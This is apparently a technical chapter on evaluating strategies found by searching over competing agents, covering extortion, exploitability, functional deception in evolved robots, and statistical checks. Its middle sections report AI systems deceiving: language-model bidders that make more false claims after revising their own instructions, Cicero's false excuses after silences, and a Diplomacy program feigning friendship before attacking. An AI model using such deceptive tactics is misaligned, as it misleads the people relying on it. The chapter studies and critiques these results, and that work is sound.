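Whether a search finds extortion depends on the score and the opponents. Harper and colleagues trained controllers to score points, and the controllers did not become extortioners, perhaps because several of their opponents retaliated harshly. The researchers suggested that rewarding the difference between the players' scores might produce something closer to extortion. Knight and colleagues report one such attempt, using controllers that remember a single round. It produced a controller that cooperates about 95% of the time after mutual cooperation and defects after anything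 else, which makes it more like a player that never forgives than an extortioner.

### Why extortion does badly in a population

An extortioner needs somebody to give in, and other extortioners don't. If two of them play each other for long enough, each must have three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Tit-for-tat causes the same problem. In a long match it earns practically the same as its opponent, and two equal surpluses can satisfy the rule only at zero. The average points per round are:

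| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner and constant cooperator | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Extortioner and tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Two extortioners | 1 | 1 |
| Two tit-for-tat players | 3 | 3 |

In a population of 12 where everyone plays everyone else, one extortioner among 11 constant cooperators averages 3.73 points, while the cooperators average 2.90, so extortion spreads. Once there are 11 extortioners and one cooperator, the extortioners average only 1.25, because they mostly play each other. The lone cooperator still gets 1.91 from every match, so it now does better than the extortioners. Two tit-for-tat players among ten extortioners also do better than the extortioners, because they can cooperate with each other.

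Knight and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. As a newcomer, ZD-Extort-4 ranked 16th of 164 in populations of two, where success depends only on outscoring the one other player, but 81st in populations of three and 145th in populations of 14. The theory describes indefinite matches and the simulated ones had a fixed length, so the two aren't exactly comparable. But the fall is large, and two other extortion strategies finished even lower in populations of 14, at 152nd and 153rd.

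So extortion can work very well for winning matches, moderately well for winning a tournament and poorly for taking over a population. Each result is valid for what it measures, so a builder has to decide which setting most resembles the one the controller will face.

### When average strength hides a weakness

Conversely, a controller can do very well on average and still have a weakness that barely affects its average. Suppose a game-playing program wins 95% of its ordinary games but always loses from one kind of position, which comes up in one game in 500. That weakness lowers its win rate from 95% to 94.8%, a drop nobody would notice. But an opponent that can steer the program into that position in 90% of their games will win at least 90% of them.

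More self-play may not fix this. The position appears in only 0.2% of the program's games, and if the program's own copies avoid the position for other reasons, there is little reason for it to learn to steer towards it. A search against a fixed copy has a better chance, because once one candidate reaches the position and wins, selection favours candidates that reach it more often. Kidney and Denzinger used the same basic arrangement against the students' robots. The defeats of superhuman Go programs show that much stronger players can have weaknesses too.

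Experts who study a program closely may not find such a weakness even if it exists. In 2017, some of the world's best poker professionals lost to the program Libratus, even though at the end of each day its developers gave them a log of every hand it had held. Noam Brown, who led the team, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that a poker player normally sees maybe a third of an opponent's hands.

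This is good evidence that Libratus had no weakness that experts could find and use within the competition. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, which depends on the best possible opponent. A search could play far more hands against a copy of the program than people could, and try strategies that no professional would consider.

The obvious way to fix a weakness is to train the program against the opponent that exposed it, as the league behind AlphaStar routinely did. But beating that opponent doesn't show that the program has become harder to exploit. In the rock-paper-scissors search that went in circles, every new player beat the last one but was just as exploitable.

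The builder therefore has to run a new search against the repaired program, with at least as much computation as the first one used. If the search quickly finds another winning opponent, the repair has only replaced one weakness with another. If it needs a hundred times as many games to find one, the program is still exploitable, but its weaknesses are much harder to find.

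## Strategies that mislead other agents

Some strategies work only if the opponent is mistaken. The robot that parks across the warehouse aisle gains because its rivals respond as if it had broken down. An extortioner, by contrast, can exploit an opponent that fully understands the situation.

Philosophers have traditionally required a deceiver to intend to cause a false belief. That rules out fireflies and butterflies, which have simply evolved to mislead predators or prey, and it is hard to apply to a controller made of a few dozen numbers. Functional deception drops the requirement. It has three conditions, which a researcher can test in a simulation:

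1. One agent produces a cue, meaning anything another agent can observe.
2. The other agent acts as if something false were true.
3. The agent that produced the cue gains.

The parked robot meets all three, and its cue is simply standing still.

A robot that switches off its light when it finds something valuable is only hiding its find by withholding a cue. A robot that flashes at random may send others the wrong way, but its flashing is noise unless their mistakes raise its score. Lying requires a speaker to believe a statement is false and want somebody to accept it, which a replay can't establish. The evolved aircraft that drew its opponent into a turn probably wasn't deceptive, since the opponent was reacting to its real position. A controller would be deceptive if it copied another strategy's opening handshake and then defected.

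### Does the definition cover too much?

Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, objects that functional theories of deception run into trouble with cases where the two sides cooperate perfectly and nobody is exploited. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two warehouse robots share a score, and one of them scouts an aisle for the other. Its light has only two settings, but the aisle can be in three conditions:

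| Aisle | Light | What the partner does | Time taken | Time if it knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Off | Drives in at full speed | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Partly blocked | Off | Drives in at full speed, then brakes | 35 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Blocked | On | Takes a detour | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |

When the aisle is partly blocked, the partner acts as if it were clear. The scout gains too, because turning the light on would have sent its partner on the 40-second detour. The robots are just using a crude signal as well as they can, even though all three conditions seem to hold.

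One reply is to make the third condition stricter by comparing the producer's score with the score it would get if the other agent knew the truth. The scout would do better with a fully informed partner (30 seconds instead of 35), so the partner's mistake hurts its score. The parked robot would do worse with fully informed rivals, because they would know it was about to move.

The first three conditions still include the equivalent of white lies, where both agents gain from the mistake. A simulation records each agent's score, so a researcher who cares mainly about exploitation can add a fourth condition, that the misled agent loses. *Deception as mimicry* defends the functional approach against other objections by connecting deception with mimicry, and argues that the usual game-theoretic models tend to suggest the wrong kind of definition. For controller search, it seems most useful to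 keep the broad definition and report the misled agent's loss separately.

### Bluffing with three cards

A search for higher scores alone can produce misleading play. Kuhn poker is small enough to show this by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player can bet another chip or check (pass). After a bet, the second player can fold and lose the chip already in the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins. After a check, the second player can also bet or check.

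Suppose the first player starts by betting only with a king. A second player with a queen soon learns to fold to a bet, because a bet always means the first player has the king. Betting with a jack then becomes worthwhile. Checking with a jack loses one chip. Betting wins one chip when the opponent has the queen and folds, and loses two when the opponent has the king and calls, for an average loss of half a chip. A search that keeps whatever scores better will therefore start to bluff, even though the score doesn't measure deception.

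Bluffing with every jack goes too far. This is how the second player does with a queen when the first player bets every king and various shares of its jacks:

| Jacks bet | Chance that a bet means a king | Average result of calling | Result of folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −2 | −1 |
| One in three | 75% | −1 | −1 |
| All | 50% | 0 | −1 |

In the middle row, calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips the rest of the time, so it averages 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The player with the queen is therefore indifferent between calling and folding. If that player calls one time in three, the first player is also indifferent about betting a jack, because the jack loses one chip on average with or without a bet. These are the betting rates in one equilibrium of the game. In the other equilibria, the first player bets both kings and jacks less often.

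Each bluff that makes a player holding a queen fold meets the three conditions for functional deception. But the player who folds has judged the odds correctly, because the bettor holds a king three times in four. Ignoring bets would not improve that player's results. A researcher would have to measure the opponent's exploitability to show that it has a weakness, since a successful bluff is not evidence of one.

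The poker program Libratus used the same balance with very large bets. In the interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Noam Brown says it sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. A professional with the second-best possible hand could spend five minutes deciding whether to call. Strong players had dismissed the strategy because they associated it with bad play, but Brown says it is extremely effective with the right balance of hands.

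### Robots competing for food

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved groups of ten simulated robots in a 3-metre-square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost a point for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. Each robot could also light up a blue ring that the others could see, but this signal had no meaning at the start.

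The controller was a small neural network with ten inputs and three outputs. Two inputs registered food and poison, and the other eight gave the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view. Two outputs drove the tracks, and the third turned the blue light on or off. Evolution set the 30 weights connecting inputs to outputs, starting from random values.

Only eight robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that revealed the food helped the others but reduced its own chance of feeding. The researchers varied whether the robots in a group were clones or unrelated, and whether selection picked the best individual robots or all the robots from the best groups. With clones or group selection, a robot's weights could spread because it had helped the others.

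The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, and compared the results with groups whose blue lights they had disabled:

| Group members | Selection | Where robots signalled | Group score compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
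| Unrelated | Best groups | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food | Lower |

Robots that were clones selected by group approached blue light in all 12 runs where it marked food, and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked poison. Marking food worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197. But none of the eight poison-marking populations switched to marking food in the last 200 generations, probably because changing the signal or the response without the other would have made the signalling useless.

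Unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to emit blue light far from the food in every run, yet in 17 of the 20 runs the others still tended to approach it. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive signalling. They suggest that robots flashed at random in the early generations, and because successful robots gathered at the food, most of the light came from there, so approaching it was a good way to find food. Once robots approached the light, flashing elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food.

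The study provides good evidence for the cue and the response, but less direct evidence that the signallers benefited, because the table compares whole groups. The most direct test would compare otherwise identical robots that do and don't light up away from the food.

### Why the robots never stopped giving information

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied the unrelated, individually selected robots in more detail. First they forced every robot to flash at random half the time. From the third generation on, blue light was brighter near the food than elsewhere because robots gathered there. After generation 9, the robots were clearly attracted to blue light, which supports the proposed first step.

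To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from brightest to darkest in blue and recorded how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are those proportions, the uncertainty about the food's direction is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

and the information index is

(ln 4 − H) / ln 4

The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if it is always in the quarter with the same rank. For example, if the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, the index is about 0.12.

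When Mitri and colleagues let the robots' control of the light evolve, the index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply until about generation 46. Robots that lit up near the food attracted other robots, so selection favoured those that stayed dark there. But even after 500 generations, the lights still gave some information about where the food was, and robots were still attracted to them.

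Hiding became less valuable as it spread. When the light reveals a lot about where the food is, other robots follow it closely, and a robot that lights up at the food loses a lot. As more robots go dark, the light reveals less, so the others follow it less closely and a robot that still lights up loses little. Selection against lighting up eventually becomes so weak that new mutations restore the behaviour as fast as selection removes it.

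The data support this, though not strongly. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. In another experiment, the researchers cut the mutation and crossover rates a hundredfold after generation 250. Robots then lit up near food a third less often, but their light provided no less information about where the food was. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food, so more were there to reveal its location.

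Weak selection also left the robots very different from each other. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third were repelled by blue light rather than attracted to it.

Most of this looks like hiding rather than deception. The index alone can't distinguish the two, because it would also be 0.12 if the food lay in the darkest quarter 52% of the time. But the robots continued to approach the light, which suggests that it still pointed weakly towards food. *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2019) similarly predicts that animal signals at equilibrium should be reliable enough on average that the receiver does better by responding than by ignoring them. A misleading signal can persist if it is mixed with enough honest ones.

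### Agents that rewrite their sales pitch

Language models can produce false cues in plain words, which makes the cues easier to count. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built the Bidding Arena, a simulation where two language-model agents compete for a contract. In one of its 50 scenarios, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs at least 21 days and $3,500, and the other needs 10 days and $6,500. Neither bidder can meet both requirements, and the client sees only what the bidders say.

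GPT-4o played the client and chose the winner. It also played an auditor that compared each statement with the bidder's private profile and counted the false claims. The researchers compared its judgments with those of human experts on 50 sessions. The experts agreed with 96% of the client's choices, and agreement on which turns were deceptive had a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

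An agent could revise its strategy after a session by reading the transcript and the result, writing down what it had learned, and rewriting its own instructions. The researchers allowed only one such revision. These are the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Model | Win rate before and after | False claims per session | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
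| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 54% → 70% |

When the instructions explicitly allowed deception, win rates rose from 0–12% to 24–56%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a rare alternative can't displace.

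The results don't support such a strong claim. The agents were already making false statements in at least 84% of sessions before they revised anything, so the revision increased deception but didn't create it. The experiment also has no population for an honest newcomer to enter, and no selection step that discards worse versions.

The rise in win rates is also hard to interpret. The "before" figures are identical to those from a separate test in which each bidder made one pitch, but the agents learned from a session with five rounds. In another test, bidders argued over several rounds without revising their strategies, and the first bidder won 16% to 80% of the time, depending on the pairing. If the revised agents were also tested over several rounds, some of their improvement could come from the change of format.

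The one-pitch figures also have problems. The client is instructed to name one of the two bidders, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the multi-round test, but here they total at most 16% for any model. And with one turn per session, the share of sessions containing a false claim should equal the share of turns containing one, but Qwen's figures are 88% and 52%.

The researchers also tried steering how agents revised their strategies, using three models and ten scenarios. Agents told to win without lying did very well, and Gemini won every contract. But Gemini and Kimi still made more than five false claims per session under this instruction, compared with about 3.7 when they revised freely, so this was a poor test of how well honest agents perform. When the researchers tried strategies from one scenario in nine others, Gemini and Qwen won in all nine after being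 encouraged to deceive, and Qwen won in six of the nine (67%) after being told to be honest.

The auditor's score mostly covers whether the claim is false and whether it meets the first condition for functional deception. A bidder can lie about its experience but win because of its price. To test whether lies win contracts, a researcher could replace each false claim with the truth, leave everything else unchanged and ask the client to choose again.

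### Steering travellers past billboards

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a simplified New York City with 150 Blue agents and 100 Red agents, all run by a small language model. Blue agents tried to reach a destination without visiting billboard locations, while Red agents, whose identity was hidden, tried to talk them into going there. The Red agents were assigned to mislead, so the open question was whether Blue agents could learn whom to trust.

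After each round, the researchers labelled the agents' behaviour as desirable or undesirable and retrained them to produce more of the desirable kind. This changed the weights of the language model, whereas the bidding agents rewrote their own text instructions. Neither method produces an explicit state machine, where a researcher could look for the transition that leads to a false cue.

Over ten rounds of training, the share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to a high of 57.3%. The share that visited a billboard fell to a low of 70.7%, in a different round. Blue agents initially refused more than 90% of Red agents' billboard suggestions, but 84.6% of the agents that refused ended up at a billboard later, so an initial refusal usually didn't keep an agent away from billboards.

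Sinha and colleagues attribute much of this to persistence. Blue agents that met one Red agent visited a billboard in 56.6% of cases, compared with 94.8% for those that met several. But an agent that wanders for longer will meet more Red agents and pass more billboards, even if it ignores all advice. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish causes. Three language models rated how easily each agent was manipulated, but their ratings agreed poorly, scoring 0.20 where 1 is perfect agreement.

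The main measure counts every visit to a billboard, including visits that no Red agent suggested. Running the same journeys with the Red agents silent would show how many of those visits happen anyway.

### An expert's account of a false friend

The clearest account of a misleading strategy is one person's recollection of Diplodocus, a program Meta AI trained to play Gunboat Diplomacy. Diplomacy is a board game about European powers before the First World War, in which players form alliances and then reveal their troop movements at the same time. In the Gunboat version, players can't talk, so they have to judge each other's intentions from moves on the board.

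Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The support had no tactical purpose and looked to him like an offer of friendship. When he started to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

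On this account, all three conditions hold. But it is testimony about a single game, and the support orders may not have been a false cue when Diplodocus made them. Cooperation could have been its best option until Zijlstra lowered his guard and attacking became better. A researcher could save the position just before the support orders, play it out many times with and without them, and compare how often an attack follows. If attacks are just as common without the orders, Zijlstra probably read too much into them.

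His account of Cicero, a related program that plays the version with conversation, shows the difference between hiding and deceiving. The developers designed Cicero's messages to match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about them. A filter blocked honest messages that would have hurt its position, and Cicero stayed silent instead. In the next phase, it often apologised and claimed it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. The silence hid Cicero's plans, but the excuse was a false cue, and players often forgave the move and kept cooperating. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from its training data, where people often gave it after a silence.

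### Testing a suspected case

The robot experiments suggest blocking the signal as a simple first test. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, evolved groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness, from unrelated to all clones, with 30 runs at each level. More closely related groups found food more successfully and produced more reliable signals. The researchers then repeated the experiment with robots that couldn't see blue light. The link between relatedness and performance disappeared, which is strong evidence that it depended on signalling.

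Among unrelated robots, those that could see the light did worse than those that couldn't. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to robots suppressing information about the food. But blind robots couldn't use that information, so suppression alone doesn't explain why the sighted robots did worse than them. It would be explained if the sighted robots followed lights away from the food. This comparison makes the case for deception stronger than the 2009 results alone do.

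The blind robots evolved without sight of the signal for 500 generations, so they may have developed other ways of finding food. A more direct test is to blind robots to the signal after they have evolved with it. If they immediately find food faster, the light was misleading them. It would also be wise to blind some of the clones this way. They should do worse, since they rely on honest signals.

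To test whether a strategy works by misleading other agents, an experimenter has to block the false signal without changing anything else. In the warehouse, removing the parked robot would also clear the aisle. The experimenter could instead leave the robot parked and use the simulator to inform the rivals that it is in working order. If they then wait behind it, the strategy depended on their believing it had broken down. If they still take the longer route, the robot was winning by blocking the aisle.

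Another test is to swap the receivers. A researcher could take robots from the random-flashing experiment, which were strongly attracted to blue light, and put them among the unrelated robots that light up away from the food. If the light misleads them, they should take longer to find food than they did in their original groups, while robots that ignore blue light should be unaffected. In the warehouse, rivals that check whether a stationary robot is broken should not be fooled by one that has merely parked. Swapping also helps when blocking the cue is impractical, for example when the cue is the robot's own movement.

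The remaining test is to remove the conflict over payoffs by giving both firms' robots one shared score, then run the search again. Parking to divert a rival would only lower that score, so the behaviour should disappear. Floreano and colleagues did something similar by using clones, and the robots evolved to mark food or poison with their lights instead of lighting up in the wrong places.

Changing the payoffs can also affect how well the search works. Even with the lights disabled, Floreano and colleagues' four combinations of relatedness and selection produced different scores, and unrelated robots selected by group did worst. The researchers therefore compared each combination with control groups that had the same relatedness and selection but disabled lights. Otherwise, they could have mistaken a less effective search for an effect of the signal.

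## Testing whether a discovered strategy is real, robust and new

A search returns the controller with the highest score, and part of that score is usually luck. Checking for luck only requires running more games, so it comes first. Checks that take more effort, such as asking experts, can wait until the strategy has passed the easier ones.

### The best of a hundred equals

Suppose a search tries 100 controllers that are all as good as their opponent, and each plays five games. The chance of winning all five is 1 in 32, so about three of the 100 will have perfect records. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or 96%, so a researcher who looks only at the top of the list will almost always find a controller that has never lost but is no better than its opponent.

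This is selection bias, and it grows with the number of candidates. Among 10,000 controllers that each have a 50% chance of winning any game, there is a 70% chance that at least one wins 13 games in a row. Selection bias also explains why scores from three games were unreliable in FAMOU.

If the search used the same few random seeds throughout, the winning controller may have adapted to the starting positions those seeds produced. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it determines things like starting positions and sensor noise. Freezing the controller and playing it again on fresh seeds tests for this.

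The standard error of a win rate p over n games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an even match and 200 games, that is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. A controller that wins 104 of the 200 games (52%) could easily be no better than its opponent. One that wins 130 (65%) is more than four standard errors above 50%, so luck is not a reasonable explanation. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from 50% takes about 2,500 games.

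Selection bias can return at this stage. If a researcher retests the top ten controllers for 200 games each, and all ten have a true win rate of 50% against the opponent, the best of them will still win about 55% of its games on average. The top controller therefore needs another set of games that weren't used to choose it. If the simulator and controllers are deterministic, 200 games from the same starting position will be identical, so the researcher has to vary the starting positions.

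### Repeating the search

Retesting measures one controller. It can't show whether a second search would find the same strategy.

In *Evolving Strategies for Competitive Multi-Agent Search*, Bahçeci, Katila and Miikkulainen (2023) model companies competing to find inventions as simulated agents competing to find valuable points on a shared landscape. They ran each strategy 200 times from random starting points to measure its performance, and repeated the whole search 64 times in each environment to learn what evolution tends to produce. Testing one evolved controller in 10,000 games would measure that controller's performance precisely, but would not show what other search runs tend to produce.

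Thirty search runs give only a rough estimate of how often a search finds a behaviour. If none of the 30 runs finds it, the rate could still be about 10% per run, because at that rate there is a 4% chance that all 30 miss it. If exactly one run finds it, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.1% to 17%. One such run shows that the search can find the strategy, but a researcher who wants to see it again may need hundreds of runs.

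In the extended strategy-game study by Masek's group, the highest possible score on the simplest map was 45, but only three of twelve search runs reached it. Two reached 43, two reached 41 and five reached 40. A single run would most likely have reached 40, and whoever ran it would not have known that 45 was possible. Each run also used a different combination of mutation and crossover rates, so we can't tell how much of the spread came from the settings and how much from luck. Repeating one combination twelve times would show how much scores vary by luck alone.

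### Looking for something known to be there

When a search finds nothing interesting, there may be nothing to find, or the search may be too weak. A positive control, which is a problem with a known answer that the search should find, helps distinguish these two cases.

Masek's group built several maps this way, taking common layouts and advice on how to fight in each from a guide to designing levels for shooting games. They then checked whether evolved behaviour trees would arrive at the recommended tactics. One of the maps was the open one where blue's heavy and ranged units faced five light red units. The guide advises an outnumbered side to move deliberately and use cover, but this map had no cover except the units themselves. In the evolved solutions, the heavy unit shielded the ranged unit while it fired, and kept moving back and forth so that adjacent red units couldn't target it.

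On another map, impassable ground left only a narrow path between the two sides. The recommended tactic is to fight there, where the larger side can't attack with all its units at once. Typically, the blue heavy unit blocked the path and the ranged unit fired over it. Blue won 15 of 16 runs.

Having known answers also helped the group compare ways of reading the trees. Trees read the conventional way never won on the open map. The researchers knew that a good strategy for that map existed, so they could attribute the failure to that way of reading.

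These controls are fairly weak because the "best" tactics come from design advice rather than calculation, and the researchers judged for themselves whether the evolved behaviour matched them. Success on small maps also doesn't guarantee success on large ones. On the largest map, two of the six runs won, one drew and three lost. In two runs, the best scores were still rising at the end, while another run stalled far below them.

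A researcher can also test the search by deliberately adding a weakness for it to find. In the warehouse, the builder could program the rival robots to freeze for five seconds whenever another robot reverses twice. If 24 of 30 search runs find this weakness, a later search that finds nothing is fairly good evidence that the simulation has no other weakness that is about as easy to find. If only three runs find it, a later search that finds nothing is very weak evidence.

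The opposite control, a problem with nothing to find, is just as easy to run. Every strategy has the same expected score against an opponent that chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. If a search against that opponent returns a controller with a 70% win rate, the result shows how much luck alone can raise a score.

### New opponents and hostile ones

A controller that has passed these checks beats the opponents it trained against reliably, but it may do much worse against others, as ShinkaEvolve's capture-the-flag programs did.

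Held-out opponents have to behave differently from those used in the search, so changing only the random seed or the map isn't enough. In most of the scenarios Masek's group used, every red unit attacked the closest blue unit it could reach. Blocking a narrow path works very well against an enemy that always attacks, but it may be useless against one that also waits. Testing on more maps with the same red controller would not reveal this.

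Researchers also have to save the held-out opponents for the final test. If they test ten controllers against these opponents and report the best, the opponents have become part of the search. Results for each opponent are more informative than an average, since a controller that beats four opponents 95% of the time and always loses to the fifth still has an average win rate of 76%.

A harder test is to freeze the controller and search for its best response. If the new search finds an opponent that beats the controller in 90% of fresh games, the weakness is real. If it finds no such opponent, it may have missed one, so the researcher should report how many games the search played and whether its best score was still rising when it stopped. The researcher can also test the search on a copy of the controller with a deliberately planted weakness, where it should find an opponent that beats the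 copy.

### Changing the environment

A strategy may also depend on details of the simulated world. The simplest check is to run the unchanged controller with different settings. The parked robot's trick, for example, depends on how long its rivals wait before they treat it as broken. Suppose they always need another 15 seconds to clear the aisle, and an empty aisle saves the robot 40 seconds:

| Rivals wait before treating it as broken | Time parked | Time gained overall |
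|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 seconds | +20 |
| 10 seconds | 25 seconds | +15 |
| 20 seconds | 35 seconds | +5 |
| 30 seconds | 45 seconds | −5 |
| 60 seconds | 75 seconds | −35 |

The strategy works as long as the rivals wait less than 25 seconds. It is reasonably robust, and stating this limit makes the claim about it more useful. If the score collapsed when only the simulator's time step changed, that would suggest a fault in the simulator.

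Changing one setting at a time can miss the effects of combinations, so it also helps to draw many settings at random and report how often the strategy still works. Masek's group suggest varying the opponent's tactics, the weather and how much each side knows. They did vary how far blue could see on one map, where four blue units defended a base against 14 heavy red ones. When blue could see only two or three squares, its units stayed close together near the base. With full sight, they went out and attacked before the red units could gather. Blue won every run either way, so the win rate alone would not have shown that the best tactic depends on how far blue can see.

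Bahçeci and colleagues tested strategies across environments more systematically. Their agents search a landscape where each point is a string of bits with a value between 0 and 1. An agent can take a short step by flipping one bit or a long jump by flipping at least half of them. It can store a good point in a private memory, like a trade secret, or in a public one that every agent can read, like a patent. The first few visits to a point raise its value and the value of points nearby, but further visits lower them, as in a new market that grows and then becomes crowded.

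Each simulation had one agent under test and seven opponents that all followed the same fixed rule. Each of the six rules combined a type of move (always short steps or always long jumps) with a starting point (the best public point, the best private point, or either one at random). The landscapes came in two sizes. Strings of 20 bits give about a million points, which is plenty of room for eight agents, while strings of 10 bits give only 1,024, which the agents soon exhaust. An agent's score was the average value of the points it visited in 100 steps.

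No handwritten rule was best everywhere. Short steps from private points generally worked best on the large landscape, while long jumps usually worked better on the small one. The researchers then compared strategies evolved in three ways:

| Evolved against | Result in the six environments |
|---|---|
| The opponents of that one environment | Highest score in every environment |
| Seven environments in turn | Second among evolved strategies in every environment |
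| One mixed group with an opponent of each kind | Third, but on average within 1% of second place |

The mixed group needed only one-seventh of the simulation time because each candidate played in one environment instead of seven. The comparison shows that a strategy gave up little by being general. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar environments, because the strategy in the middle row had trained in all six environments where it was tested. The strategy from the mixed group had a slightly harder test because, although it had met every kind of opponent, it had never faced seven of the same kind at once.

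The study also compared evolved strategies with a conventional tree search that looks two moves ahead. On the large landscape, the tree search examined 211 points at each step, compared with about eight for an evolved strategy. With no limit on its computation, the tree search did about as well as the other methods. When the researchers limited it to the same number of points as an evolved strategy, it made almost no progress. But this limit covers only the computation during the test. Each evolved strategy came from a search over 500 generations of 100 candidates, and the tree search needed no such preparation. A fair report would include the computation each method used both before and during the test.

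### From a cheap simulator to a real aircraft

Researchers can usually change fidelity, or how closely a simulator imitates the real system, only by moving to another simulator. Papasimeon and Benke explain that searches tend to happen in a crude simulator because detailed ones take longer to learn and more resources to run. Learning to use a production simulator typically takes a two-week course, whereas most researchers finished the tutorials for ACE0, a simpler simulator, in a day or two. It therefore makes sense to search in the simpler simulator and test only the best strategies in the detailed one.

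The magazine Aerospace America describes this process for the X-62A VISTA, an American experimental jet. The developers randomly varied the simulated dynamics during training, hoping the real aircraft's dynamics would fall within the range the agents had learned to handle. The best agents moved from low- to medium- and then high-fidelity simulations. In the last virtual tests, test pilot students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to fly. At least five agents went on to half a dozen live flights.

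Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the aircraft evaded an incoming missile, in what appears to be the same series. The missile was simulated, so the flight tested whether a real aircraft could carry out the manoeuvre, but the manoeuvre's effect on a missile still depended on a model.

Live trials are also too few to measure reliability. If a manoeuvre works in six trials out of six, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39%. Live trials are much better for catching errors that all the simulators in the series share.

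### Removing parts to find the cause

Once a strategy is known to work in many settings, ablation can help explain why. Ablation means removing one part of a controller and running it again to see what that part contributed.

The researcher can remove a state from a finite state machine by redirecting every transition that leads to it, and remove memory by resetting the machine to its first state at every step. Setting a sensor to zero may still give the robot information, because a zero can mean that the aisle is empty. Readings recorded during a different game are a better replacement because they look normal but are unrelated to the current game. To test for deception, the researcher can block a signal in the same way, by replacing the input of the agent that receives it.

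The warehouse machine stands still in Block and drives in Enter. If it starts each step in Block and checks its sensors before acting, it will still wait until the aisle is empty and then drive in, so the trick doesn't need memory. Memory matters only if a rival comes back. Without memory, the machine would then stop, as the behaviour tree does, instead of continuing to drive.

A part can matter even if removing it changes nothing. If a robot can detect rivals with either a camera or a distance sensor, removing one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but removing both would show that the robot needs at least one. The researcher should also run the search again without the part to see whether the strategy is still possible, because ablation only shows what this particular controller uses.

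Before removing parts of a controller, it helps to record how often it uses each one. In one of Bahçeci and colleagues' environments, the evolved strategies looked very diverse, but many of the differences were in states that agents occupied less than 1% of the time, so they had no effect on the score. On the small landscape, agents spent at least 9% of their time in every state, and the evolved strategies were more alike. Someone comparing only the written strategies would have overestimated how many different ones evolution had found.

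A rarely used part can still be important. The best strategies in the study often gave a small probability to an alternative action. The handwritten rules, which gave such actions zero probability, scored significantly lower than similar evolved strategies. Usage counts are therefore good for deciding which parts to test first, but they can't replace testing.

The researchers also used counts to explain their strangest result, which was that evolution favoured public memory on the small landscape when the opponents made long jumps from public points. Evolution usually favoured private memory, which keeps an agent away from places its opponents have worn out. The researchers counted earlier visits near the places the agent went. With private memory, the agent kept returning to places it had worn out itself. Public memory greatly reduced those returns and hardly increased contact with the opponents,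 who were already jumping all over the small landscape. The total number of earlier visits therefore fell, whereas public memory raised the total in the other three environments where they made this comparison.

The counts fit the explanation well but don't prove it. A direct test would be to change the simulation so that an agent's own visits no longer lower the value of a point. If the explanation is right, evolution should then favour private memory again.

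### Merging states that do the same thing

Evolved machines are often larger than the strategies they carry out, as Osawa's were. For a finite state machine with fixed responses, a simple procedure can remove the excess without changing the strategy at all. Suppose a search for the repeated prisoner's dilemma returns this machine, which starts in state 1:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
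|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Cooperate | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Cooperate | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | Defect | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
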